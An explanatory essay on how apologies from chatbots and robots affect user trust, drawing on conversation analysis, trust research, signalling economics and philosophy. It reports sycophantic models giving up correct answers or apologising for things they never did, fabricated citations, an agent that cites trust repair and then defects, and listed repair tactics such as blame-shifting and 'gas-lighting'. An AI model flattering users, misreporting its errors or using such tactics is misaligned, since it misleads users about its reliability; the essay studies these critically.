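# Apologies from unreliable AI systems and their effect on user trust

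## Repair, apology and trust: the terms and how they are measured

Chatbots, robots and other automated systems make mistakes, and many respond much as a person might, by admitting the mistake, apologizing, explaining what went wrong or promising to do better. Robotics researchers began studying how service robots could recover after a breakdown in the 2000s, and work on chatbots followed. Most of this research is about whether an apology restores the trust lost after a failure. Whether restoring trust is good depends on how often the system fails, so it helps to distinguish what the system says, what the user thinks of it, and what the user then does.

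Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a source on coffee and sleep, and it cites an article with an author, journal and page numbers. The student finds that the article doesn't exist and tells the chatbot. The reply begins "You're right, that article does not exist", which is an acknowledgement that an error happened. "I'm sorry you lost time looking for it" expresses regret. "I wrote the reference without looking it up" is an explanation, "that was my fault" accepts responsibility, and "from now on I will check every reference" is a promise. The reply ends with a correction, which gives a sleep institute's 2019 survey as the source.

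An acknowledgement becomes an apology when it comes with regret or an acceptance of blame, and stronger remorse ("I feel terrible about this") is contrition. The student would learn just as much about coffee from the acknowledgement and the correction alone. Without the correction, the apology would still be complete, but the student would have no source. The survey might also be invented, and the student can find that out only by looking it up.

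### Fixing the talk and fixing the relationship

The term "repair" comes from conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded everyday talk. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used it for whatever speakers do about trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. They preferred it to "correction" because much repair doesn't correct an error. In one of their examples, a speaker stops mid-sentence to search for a classmate's name, then comes up with "Karen". Errors can also go unrepaired, as when a saleswoman makes a grammatical mistake while recommending perfumes and her customer just says "uh huh".

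They sorted repairs by who points out the trouble and who fixes it, which gives four combinations. Usually the speaker does both, often before the sentence is over. Sometimes the speaker gets stuck and the listener supplies the missing name, and sometimes the listener signals trouble and the speaker fixes it. Rarely, the listener does both, and listeners who do this tend to soften the correction with "I think" or turn it into a question. A listener who plainly knows the right word often only points out the wrong one. In one extract a man says he likes "that waider over there", his friend repeats "Wait-er?", and the man answers "Waitress, sorry".

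The student's complaint about the missing article works the same way, with the listener pointing out the problem and the speaker fixing it. This is sensible among adults because speakers can usually check themselves, but it is less obviously sensible with a language model. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models maths problems and then questioned the answers. After a bare "Are you sure?", a DeepSeek model kept only 57% of its correct answers to solvable problems. GPT-4o, by contrast, repeated its wrong first answers to solvable problems more than 70% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the model to check its answer as a person would, and it may not. Schegloff and colleagues noticed that people seem to skip the hint and correct outright when they talk to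 children or to others still learning. That may be a better way to talk to a chatbot.

Repair is common in conversation between people. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. It also describes an experiment in which people started repairs less often when they conversed through a text interface, and less often still when they knew a machine had produced the words. If that holds for today's chatbots, users leave more problems unrepaired with a machine than they would with a person. Conversational agents also have trouble recognising when users do start a repair, according to *Mm, Wat?* (2025), a study of how to detect repair attempts in recorded Dutch conversations.

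In robot research, "repair" instead means trust repair, which is anything done after a failure to restore lost trust. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) lists apology, explanation, denial and promise as typical strategies. Denial can repair trust without correcting a wrong answer, because a user who believes the denial continues to trust the system.

The man with the waitress repaired both the word and any slight awkwardness at once, but a speaker can easily repair one without the other. In another extract from the 1977 paper, a speaker who has just said "I don't know why" is asked "You don't know?" and replies "No I don't. I'm sorry." The apology eases the awkwardness but doesn't change the claim.

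Language models often apologise without changing their answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) put scripted objections to the answers of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. They coded separately what happened to the original claim, how the reply treated the user, and whether it contained an explicit apology. A third of the replies did. Of those, 59% kept the original claim, compared with 65% of all replies, which implies about 68% of the replies without an apology. Replies with an apology were therefore only slightly more likely to have changed the answer. Keeping the claim is often correct, since the objections were templates applied whether or not the first answer was right, and an apology beside a correct answer does little harm. But it can mislead a user who takes "I apologise" to mean that the answer has changed.

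### What goes into an apology

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review centred on studies published between 2020 and 2023, gives the fullest list of the components of an apology. It names twelve, drawn from the literature on human apologies. Nine are usually expressed in words, while the last three in the table show mostly in manner or later conduct. The right-hand column applies the list to the false citation.

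| Component | What it does | In the citation example |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Marks the words as an apology | "I'm sorry" |
| Responsibility | Takes the blame | "That was my fault" |
| Affirmation | Shows awareness of the problem and its effects | "That article does not exist" |
| Explanation | Gives the background to the behaviour | "I wrote the reference without looking it up" |
| Moral admission | Recognises a moral side to the harm | Missing; it might run "I should not have presented it as real" |
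| Regret | Expresses remorse and a wish that it had not happened | "I'm sorry you lost time" |
| Reform | Resolves to prevent a repeat | "From now on I will check every reference" |
| Repair | Offers to make good the harm | The 2019 survey |
| Petition | Asks for forgiveness | Missing |
| Dialogue | Listens and responds to the injured party | Missing; it might ask what the source was for |
| Engagement | Shows concern for the injured party | The mention of lost time |
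| Demonstration | Keeps the promises made | Later references that turn out to exist |

(The eighth row is a third meaning of "repair". Here it is an offer of remedy, which for a chatbot mostly means a correction.)

Few real apologies contain all twelve, and some of the boundaries between them are unclear. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that, even after their review, they could not say precisely what counts as regret, which other writers confuse with the cue or with taking blame. This makes experiments hard to compare, since two teams can both report testing a "regretful" apology but use different wording. The review also lists twelve conditions that affect how people respond to an apology, including its timing, the severity of the harm, and how human the system looks.

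On their account, an apology can comfort the injured party, reaffirm the standard that the offender broke, and provide information. For an unreliable system, the information matters most, because knowing what failed lets the listener adjust what to expect next time. An apology that includes "I sometimes invent page numbers" provides this information, while "I'm sorry for the confusion" may comfort the student but doesn't help them decide which of the other references to check.

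According to the review, a system that apologises properly must detect the failure if no user has reported it, work out its own part in the harm, explain the cause, and change its later behaviour. A system can produce the words of an apology without any of these abilities. Some would go further and deny that software without beliefs or intentions can apologise at all. Demonstration, the change in later behaviour, deserves particular attention because users cannot see it in the reply and have to wait for it.

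### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Predictability alone is not enough for trust, since employees won't trust a boss with bad news if he always punishes the person who brings it.

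They traced trust to three judgements about the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Researchers who study failures draw on this scheme to separate competence violations, where the system could not do the task, from integrity violations, where it was dishonest or broke a principle. The false citation could be seen as either. One student might conclude that the chatbot is bad at references, while another might feel lied to because the invented citation included page numbers. An apology that suits the first student may not address the second student's complaint.

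*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, is the standard reference on trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and it treats reliance as a behaviour. An intention comes between the two, and other factors, including workload and self-confidence, can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is closer to the intention than to the attitude, but in both accounts a person can trust without relying, or rely without much trust.

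Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and what the system can do. People who overtrust a system rely on it when they should not. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let the navigation system carry on while it was malfunctioning. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust also causes problems, and they mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

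More trust is not always better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a student needs 100 references. Checking one takes five minutes and always reveals whether it is false, while a false reference that goes unchecked takes an hour to correct later.

| | Student checks nothing | Student checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with 5 false references in 100 | 300 minutes lost | 500 minutes lost |
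| Assistant with 40 false references in 100 | 2,400 minutes lost | 500 minutes lost |

Checking a reference takes five minutes and missing a false one wastes sixty, so checking saves time overall when more than one reference in twelve is false. If an apology after a failure persuades a student who had been checking every reference to stop, the student saves 200 minutes with the better assistant but loses 1,900 with the worse one. A questionnaire that measured only whether trust had recovered would record the same success in both cases.

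Lee and See note that trust can be more or less specific to a function or a moment. After the false citation, a well-calibrated student would trust the chatbot less on references but about as much as before on spelling. A student whose trust is not specific would either trust the whole system less or forgive all of it. An apology that names the function that failed at least gives the student a specific function to trust less.

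### Four things that researchers measure

The simplest outcome is a preference or rating. Researchers show people several replies to the same failure and ask which they like, or how sincere or competent each one seems. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares preferences among rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from language-model chatbots. Researchers measure stated trust with a questionnaire about the system itself. They measure reliance by observing behaviour, such as whether people take the next piece of advice or how far they move their own estimate towards the system's. Continued use is whether people come back over the following weeks or months, and researchers usually need usage records to measure it.

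The four measures often don't rise and fall together. Harland and colleagues mention an early robot study in which an apology restored how likeable the robot seemed but did much less for how intelligent it seemed. People can like a machine's politeness without changing their view of its competence. When they do, an experimenter who asks how much they like the machine gets a different result from one who counts how often they take its advice.

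Continued use is probably the measure furthest from trust. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people cooperate without trusting when they have no alternative, and an employee whose company pays for only one assistant will keep using it however badly it performs. Someone may also sincerely rate an apology highly but never return, because the task is finished or a rival product is better. Increased reliance after an apology is good only if the system's advice was right, so a study needs to record when the system was wrong as well as how often people followed its advice.

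### Manners towards machines

The expectation that apologies from machines should work rests largely on a finding from experiments in the 1990s, known as "computers are social actors", that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people in these experiments returned a computer's politeness and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment.

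The best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. They were kinder when they answered on the machine that had taught them, as etiquette requires when rating a human teacher to his face. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on that machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten people in each group.

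Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and got a mean rating of 5.7 on both machines. Her explanation is that a computer that commented on your performance was new and strange in the early 1990s but is ordinary now. If she is right, people will also become less polite to chatbots as they get used to them. She also allows that participants may have been polite in both rooms because they now assume all computers are connected.

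It is unclear how far this effect carries over to apologies. The computer in both experiments avoided "I", showed no emotion and had no face or voice, while a chatbot apologizes in the first person and expresses feelings. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* takes the null result into account and still predicts that the effect will hold for language models, because they are new and give richer social cues. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) notes that people judge polite systems more trustworthy even when the politeness serves no social function. This is some support, but it concerns ratings, and the 1994 result is a reason to be cautious about those. If people rate a machine more favorably when the machine itself asks, a trust questionnaire inside the chat window will overstate their trust.

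Apologies from AI systems have changed since most of this research began. In older systems, a designer wrote both the apology and the rule that triggered it, such as playing the apology when a robot drops a cup. The wording was always the same, which suited experimenters, and anyone could look up the trigger. A language model instead learns to apologize from vast amounts of human text, in which people often respond to complaints by saying sorry, and from further training on human ratings of its replies. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such models reproduce the surface markers of politeness but do not apply politeness norms reliably across cultures, and tend to fall back on English-speaking habits.

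Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier work that traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, partly to biases in what human raters prefer. In their example, a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, is told that this is "completely false", apologises for the oversight and offers Edinburgh instead. In a scripted system, that apology would have come from a rule that someone could find and delete, whereas here the user's displeasure was enough to produce it. Models differ in how readily they give way. In the tests by Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

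## What an apology can tell a user about future reliability

If a chatbot apologises to everyone who complains, users learn nothing from the apology about how reliable its next answer will be. An apology is informative only if systems that are about to improve apologise more often than systems that aren't. Economists call such a message a signal, and *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) builds a theory of apologies on this idea. Psychologists have tested which responses restore trust between people, and the most effective response is sometimes false or one that the theory would treat as uninformative.

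### Why cheap apologies carry little information

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, set out a version of the theory for late taxi rides. The firm is either good or bad. It knows which, but the customer doesn't, and one late ride doesn't settle the matter because traffic delays good firms too. After the late ride the firm decides whether to apologise, at some cost. The customer revises her opinion, finds out how good the alternative is, and stays if the firm still looks better. Apologising is worthwhile for the firm when

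profit per customer × increase in the chance that she stays > cost of the apology.

Suppose the customer is worth $100 to the firm and an apology raises her chance of staying from 60% to 66%. The firm gains $6 on average before the cost of any coupon, so it would offer a $5 coupon with the apology but not a $10 one.

If apologising costs good and bad firms the same and they gain the same from keeping a customer, either both apologise or neither does, and the customer learns nothing. Halperin and colleagues argue that an apology can distinguish good firms from bad ones only if apologising costs good firms less, good firms gain more from keeping the customer, or the two kinds of firm fail in different situations. They think the gain from keeping the customer is most likely to matter when people buy repeatedly. Repeat customers eventually discover that a firm is bad and leave, so a bad firm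 has less reason to spend money on keeping them now.

A firm spends almost nothing to have its chatbot apologize, so any increase in the chance that the user stays is enough to justify an apology, whether the system is good or bad. In the model, when every firm apologizes equally often, the effect of an apology on users' beliefs tends towards zero.

Signalling also requires the sender to have information that the receiver lacks. A language model often can't predict whether it will repeat a mistake. Its apology could therefore be honest, in the sense that the model has no information to the contrary, and still be useless for predicting whether the mistake will recur.

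Ho's theory distinguishes apologies by what might make them believable. Some involve a payment and others a promise. A "status" apology admits to being bad at something, which can be credible because it loses the firm business of that kind. If a ride firm admits that it's poor at airport runs, a customer should book fewer of them but may think better of the firm for trips downtown. A user needs something close to this from an assistant that invents references but spells well. However, Halperin and colleagues detected no such shift between types of ride in their field experiment with Uber riders.

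Excuses are the easiest kind of apology to make. A column by the theory's creator on the economics site VoxEU describes "it wasn't my fault" as perhaps the least effective apology, but adds that it could work with proof that is hard to fake. An assistant makes this kind of excuse when it says "the library search was switched off, so I wrote the reference from memory." The excuse has some value if the user can open a log and see that no search took place.

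*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes a sincere apology as combining two kinds of evidence. An accurate account of what happened and why it hurt shows that the offender understands the injured person's needs, and the effort of producing it shows that the offender values the relationship. This would explain why many people don't regard an apology written by ChatGPT as an apology. A language model can write a detailed, sympathetic account as easily as a vague one, so the detail isn't evidence that it values the relationship. The detail can still be useful, but only if the reader can check it.

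Halperin and colleagues also use their model to predict that apologies do the least good after moderately late rides, because a very late ride probably means a storm or an accident that would have delayed anyone. They illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, one for good firms and one for bad, but under those curves a later ride is always stronger evidence of a bad firm. The prediction requires assuming that rare, large shocks hit both kinds of firm alike. With that assumption, it seems reasonable for assistants too. A user can learn a good deal about how well a chatbot handles references from a convincing false one, but little from an hour-long outage.

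It's less clear that people discount easily made apologies as the theory says they should. *Predictable and predictive emotions* notes that anonymous people with a known record of breaking trust often persuade others to trust them again with only promises and apologies. According to the normative dilution hypothesis, apologies lose their value as they become common. FORRT, an open-science group that tracks replications, lists a failed replication of this effect under *Apologies demanded yet devalued*. In that 2026 study, Trofimchuk and Littman found no evidence of the effect among 1,075 Australians. They tested political apologies, which are very different from a chatbot's, but their result doesn't support the expectation that users will learn to ignore routine apologies, and if users don't learn this, even worthless apologies will keep working on them.

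A user cannot rely on the reason a model gives for apologising. *From Apology to Action* (2026), which examines whether language-model agents cooperate after apologising, points out that a model may give "repair trust" as its reason and then defect.

### A worked example

The student with the invented article can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the fault in the assistant's referencing is now either fixed, in which case 95% of its references exist, or still there, in which case 70% do. The student thinks there is a 30% chance that it is fixed. The expected reliability of the next reference is therefore

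0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775.

If an assistant would have apologised in the same words whether or not anyone had fixed the fault, the apology is not evidence of a fix. Its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the apology is if the fault has been fixed as if it hasn't, is 1. A student who put the chance of a fix at 30% and the reliability at 0.775 before the apology should keep both estimates, however warm the apology was.

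Suppose instead that the assistant gives a specific diagnosis the student can check, such as the one about the library search, and that an assistant whose fault has been fixed is four times as likely to give it as one whose fault remains. The odds of a fix were 3 to 7, and multiplying by four makes them 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. Expected reliability rises to about 0.86. Four or five correct references in a row would have raised the student's confidence by about as much.

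Then another reference turns out to be false. The chance of this is 30% if the fault persists and 5% if it is fixed, so the odds of a fix fall by a factor of six, from 12:7 to 2:7. Expected reliability is now about 0.76. Without the diagnosis, the same failure would have lowered the odds from 3:7 to 1:14, and expected reliability to about 0.72.

| Expected reliability | No diagnosis, or an apology that comes regardless | Checkable diagnosis |
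|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant's reply | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| After the reply | 0.775 | 0.86 |
| After one further false reference | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| After two | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Trust falls further after the broken assurance, by about 0.10 compared with 0.06, but it ends up higher than it would have without the diagnosis. This is appropriate, because the diagnosis was real evidence and one failure doesn't cancel all of it. An experimenter who measured only the drop would wrongly conclude that the diagnosis had done harm.

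Trust ends up lower only if the student counts the false assurance itself against the assistant. If the student just decides that the diagnosis was worthless, the estimate returns to 0.72, the same as that of a student who never heard one. Perhaps a system that misreports its own repairs is worse than either of the two possibilities the student started with.

In Halperin and colleagues' account of promises, a firm that apologises faces a penalty if it fails again. They imagine a customer telling a firm whose ride was late that she will forgive it if it apologises, but will then leave at once if it is late again. Good firms accept this deal by apologising, while bad firms keep quiet and let her judge them on their record. If a firm apologises and is late again, both the late ride and the broken promise count against it. They cite a laboratory trust game by Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow as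 a case of broken promises backfiring, and repeated apologies also backfired among the Uber riders they studied.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in the deal. By accepting it, the firm shows that it is good, which gives the customer a reason to forgive the second late ride. She needs a motive other than calculation to carry out her threat to leave, and the paper suggests emotion. The threat is also empty if she can't leave, as with the employee who has only one assistant to use.

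The example so far assumes that the student infers nothing when the assistant gives no diagnosis. Suppose that assistants give a diagnosis 60% of the time when the fault is fixed and 15% of the time when it isn't. An assistant that gives none is then more likely to still have the fault, and the student's estimate should drop from 0.775 to 0.74 before any further failure. Averaged over the replies the student might have received, the estimate stays at exactly 0.775. The average stays the same for any signal that people interpret correctly, because signals that raise the estimate are balanced by signals that lower it. So if a company finds wording that raises trust after every failure, whether or not it has fixed anything, its users are overestimating how much the wording tells them about future reliability.

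The same diagnosis would have less effect later. A student who has already seen dozens of false references might put the chance of a fix at 2%, and the diagnosis would then move that student's estimate only from 0.705 to 0.72. Halperin and colleagues likewise predict that firms' apologies should work best early in a relationship, while the customer is still unsure, and less well with each repetition.

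### Failures of ability and failures of honesty

The student in the example cares only about how often references turn out to be false, but real people also care whether the other party misled them deliberately. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment designed to separate the two concerns.

In one study, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter confronts the candidate with a report from her last employer that she filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version she did it because she didn't know the tax code well enough, a failure of competence, and in the other she did it on purpose, a failure of integrity. The candidate then either accepted responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation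 and blamed office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales.

In a pilot with 71 other students, the accusation alone lowered willingness to hire her from 5.28 to 3.26 when she was accused of ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 when she was accused of cheating.

In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same videos and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had either found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives the average ratings from the first experiment, where nobody learned whether she was guilty, and from the half of the second where the board found her guilty.

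| Accusation and reply | Integrity, truth unknown | Hiring, truth unknown | Integrity, found guilty | Hiring, found guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Cheating, apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Cheating, denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

When people didn't know whether an accusation was true, apologizing worked better than denial if the accusation was ignorance, and denial worked better if it was cheating. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people assume a skilled accountant can have a bad day but an unskilled one can't do difficult work by luck, so they infer little about skill from one failure. People also assume that an honest accountant never cheats, while a dishonest one behaves honestly when it suits her, so they infer a lot from one act of cheating. Admitting ignorance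 therefore does little damage, and the promise to improve outweighs it. Admitting to cheating does more damage because it confirms what people find hardest to forgive.

In the terms of the worked example, people assign a small likelihood ratio to an error and a large one to a lie. That may be sensible when judging accountants, but it works less well for language models. A person who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly copy a reference correctly, but a language model can do the mathematics and still invent the reference. A user who excuses the error because the model is good at mathematics will therefore probably trust the next reference too much.

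After the accusation of ignorance, students rated the candidate as more honest if they heard an apology than if they heard a denial, but hardly any more competent (4.56 against 4.46). If this carries over to the student with the false citation, an apology would improve the student's opinion of the chatbot's honesty but would not change their opinion of its referencing. The number of references worth checking depends only on how reliable the referencing is, and a general question about trust would not separate that from honesty.

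Neither reply fully repaired the damage. Ratings after either one were well above those recorded after the accusation in the pilot, but generally below the pilot's starting ratings.

Later work on people has mostly found the same pattern. In a paper on how organisations should answer accusations, Fuoli and colleagues say that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found denial to work better after deliberate abuses of trust, and apology after failures of skill. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), a follow-up led by Ferrin, added a reply that neither confirms nor denies. According to *Denial and Empathy*, both this reticence and an apology were poor responses to an integrity violation.

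Results are more mixed outside the job interview. After an organisation's ethical failure, people can find an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to apologise, and this credibility partly makes up for the admission of guilt. A pilot test using a sports case found no interaction between the type of failure and the type of response. The difference between competence and integrity seems to hold in the setting where researchers first found it. Whether it applies to a chatbot depends partly on whether users think a chatbot can be dishonest.

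### When a false answer works better

Students' hiring ratings for a candidate who had cheated were 0.88 points higher after a denial than after an apology if the truth never came out, and 1.25 points lower if it did. These results come from two experiments with different students, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, but it implies that denial gave her a higher hiring rating on average whenever the chance of discovery was below about 41%. Even after the board had found her guilty of cheating, lying did not lower her perceived integrity, which students rated at 2.72 if she had lied and 2.63 if she had confessed.

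Kim and colleagues describe this as an irrational tendency to reward false denials, and recommend that managers place either more trust in people who have been honest or less in people who have lied.

A false apology for a mistake of ignorance barely lowered the candidate's hiring score. After the board cleared her, she scored 5.20 if she had apologised and 5.31 if she had truthfully denied the mistake. A chatbot that apologises for a correct answer because the user objected is doing much the same thing, and these ratings suggest that users would hardly hold it against the chatbot even after finding out that the answer was right. The penalty for falsely confessing to cheating was much larger (4.38 against 5.67), but this result is less relevant to chatbots because they seldom apologise for fraud.

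The way an offender describes the failure may matter more than the choice between apology and denial. The tax return was the same in every version of the video, and only the explanation for the error differed. A chatbot could make an invented citation sound like a slip by saying "I mixed up two sources". A designer who cared only about trust would have the chatbot call every failure a slip and apologise for it, and deny only what looked like dishonesty, without needing to know what had actually happened.

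Denial did best when nobody could establish the facts, but users who check can often establish a chatbot's errors easily. When the candidate's guilt came out, students were far more willing to hire her if she had admitted it, whether the fault was ignorance or cheating. Honesty puts an assistant at less of a disadvantage with users who check its answers than with those who don't, who are also the people its errors hurt most.

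### Repairing trust and dampening it

All of these experiments count a higher rating as a success. That makes sense for a wrongly accused accountant, but an assistant that gets 30% of its references wrong may already have more trust than it deserves. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) therefore pairs trust repair, which raises trust that is too low, with trust dampening, which lowers trust that is too high.

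De Visser and colleagues' methods for dampening trust include warning that the system may do badly under present conditions, expressing less confidence, stating what it can't do, and asking for help. They recommend dampening after a lucky guess or an unnoticed mistake. An assistant following this advice would tell the student, unprompted, that it hadn't checked three earlier references either. Some of their methods for repairing trust are less scrupulous. Besides apology and explanation, they list blaming someone else, playing down the error, and "gas-lighting", by which they mean stating that no error occurred. These count as repair because they define it by its aim of raising trust.

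One theoretical proposal is that a system that predicts a failure should lower users' expectations beforehand, while one that fails unexpectedly should try to repair trust afterward. The second half looks doubtful for unreliable systems. A failure that surprises the user often means that the user trusted the system too much, in which case the disappointment corrects that trust and repair would undo the correction.

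But users can lose too much trust after an error. de Visser and colleagues note that people tend to start with high expectations of machines and may then punish them more harshly than they would a person. One bad reference might take a student from trusting every citation to trusting none, and restoring some of that trust would then be justified even for a mediocre assistant. Whether to raise or lower a user's trust depends on how much they trust the assistant now and how much its reliability warrants.

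*CRiDiT* (2026), a system for testing trust calibration while people use AI, subtracts an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. When the difference passes a threshold in either direction, the system shows the user a warning and sends the language model a prompt, each tailored to whether trust is too high or too low.

In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.1, the student's initial estimate of 0.775 is close enough if the fault persists but 0.175 too low if it is fixed. After the diagnosis, the estimate rises to 0.86, which is close enough if the fault is fixed but 0.16 too high if it persists. The same sensible reading of the same reply therefore corrects undertrust if the fault is fixed and creates overtrust if it persists. To tell these cases apart, the software needs a measure of reliability that doesn't come from the assistant's account of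 itself, such as a count of how many of its recent references exist.

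## Whether a chatbot can apologise, and who answers for its errors

A user told Microsoft Copilot that one of its answers "the other day" had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, then asked what the question had been about. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) collects several exchanges like this and argues that none of them contains a real apology. The three philosophers think a chatbot's apology is never real, which is a stronger claim than the economists' complaint that easily made apologies carry little information. A person's apology can be uninformative and still be a real apology.

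### Smith's twelve features

They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind. In such an apology, the person apologising typically:

1. acknowledges the facts
2. accepts responsibility
3. is the party actually responsible, not a bystander or spokesman
4. admits the harms at issue instead of some smaller ones
5. identifies the moral principles that make the harms wrong
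6. shares those principles with the victim
7. treats the victim as a moral agent
8. regrets the act unconditionally
9. delivers the apology to the victim
10. commits to reform and redress
11. means it, and isn't just following instructions
12. feels appropriate emotions, such as guilt and sympathy

A bank's recorded message apologising for the wait has the first and ninth features and hardly any others. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology. A chatbot seems to do better because it fits its words to the occasion, and good wording can cover the facts, the harms and even the principles. But several features depend on who is speaking, and the tenth depends on what the speaker does afterwards. Copilot also wrote that it understood how frustrating it can be to lose money. A person who wrote that could be expressing sympathy, but Magnus and colleagues hold that Copilot's words express no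 feeling.

The list alone can't show that chatbots don't apologise, as they admit. That stronger conclusion needs further arguments, because Smith meant the list as a benchmark and many human apologies fall short of it. A teenager who mumbles "sorry" on his father's orders fails the eleventh test and probably the twelfth, yet most people would say he had apologised, if badly.

### Language and moral agency

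One argument that chatbots can't apologise starts from the common view that a speaker who sincerely asserts something must believe it and intend to communicate it. If chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, they can't assert anything, and it would follow that they can't apologise either.

Magnus and colleagues also argue that apologising takes more than asserting. An apology is a performative, which means the speaker does something by saying it, as an umpire does when calling a player out. A spectator may see the play just as clearly and shout the same word, but the player isn't out until the umpire says so. Similarly, a chatbot might have accurate beliefs about its error and still lack the standing to apologise for it.

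Apologising also requires beliefs about oneself. If you hear someone say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. A chatbot produces "I" because its training text is full of other people's first-person sentences, and Magnus and colleagues argue that repeating those sentences doesn't give it first-person beliefs.

The other argument is moral. Accepting an apology means treating the other party as accountable and able to make credible commitments. On this view, chatbots can't make plans or sustain relationships, so they can't commit to reform, and better behaviour next time wouldn't show a change of heart.

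Chatbots also tend to apologise to anyone who complains. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, the blogger gets ChatGPT, in a new conversation, to apologise for a recommendation it had never made about hiring a giraffe. A person who behaved like this would be placating people, and Magnus and colleagues wouldn't call that a sincere apology. They conclude that a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one.

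Their subtitle, "Beyond bullshit", refers to Harry Frankfurt's definition of the word as speech produced with indifference to its truth. They decide that the label doesn't quite fit, since an apology can be insincere but not false. It would fit if "bullshit" also covered indifference to the record of who wronged whom.

### Why make-believe works for statements but not for apologies

Users may know all this and play along. Mallory (2023) defends that idea for chatbots' statements, arguing that people engage in make-believe when they treat the output as speech but can still gain knowledge from it, much as they do from scientific instruments and models.

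Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but use a distinction from the philosopher Kendall Walton to explain why it doesn't extend to apologies. A child who pretends that the couch is a fire engine cares about the fire engine, and could have used a bathtub instead. Someone who tells you to find Orion's belt and look up from there is also using a pretence, but you are both interested in the stars rather than the Greek hunter.

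Treating a chatbot's statements as testimony is like picturing Orion the hunter to find real stars. If the output is "the museum shuts at five", pretending that somebody asserted this gives you a claim about a real museum, which you can believe or check. Treating the chatbot's apology as an apology is more like a game of make-believe on the couch. You imagine a character who regrets something, but learn nothing about anything outside the character.

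They allow one exception. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for more serious mistakes, and didn't apologise when it had made none, users could infer from its apologies whether something had gone wrong and how badly, without having to believe that anyone was sorry. This part of the argument therefore applies only to chatbots that apologise indiscriminately, and a developer could avoid it through better training. The argument from moral agency would still apply.

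The line between statements and apologies seems slightly misplaced, even for today's chatbots. The chatbot that invented an article on coffee and sleep replied "that article does not exist" and "I wrote the reference without looking it up". Both are statements, so they can serve as make-believe testimony. The second is about the chatbot itself, which a student needs to know about when deciding whether to check the next reference. The make-believe argument is much stronger against the chatbot's regret. "I'm sorry you lost time" gives the student nothing to check, and the student can ignore it unless the chatbot's regret varies with its errors.

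### How well the premises hold

The claim that chatbots have no beliefs is open to dispute. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. A state that tracks the truth and affects the output is at least somewhat like a belief. Williams and Bayne also cite "function vectors", internal states that can trigger a task such as translating into Spanish, which may function partly as intentions.

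They conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparable to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. The toddler may not grasp everything that assertion involves, but she is doing more than making noise. Magnus and colleagues cite this paper but are "less sanguine". They add that even a chatbot capable of assertion might be unable to apologise.

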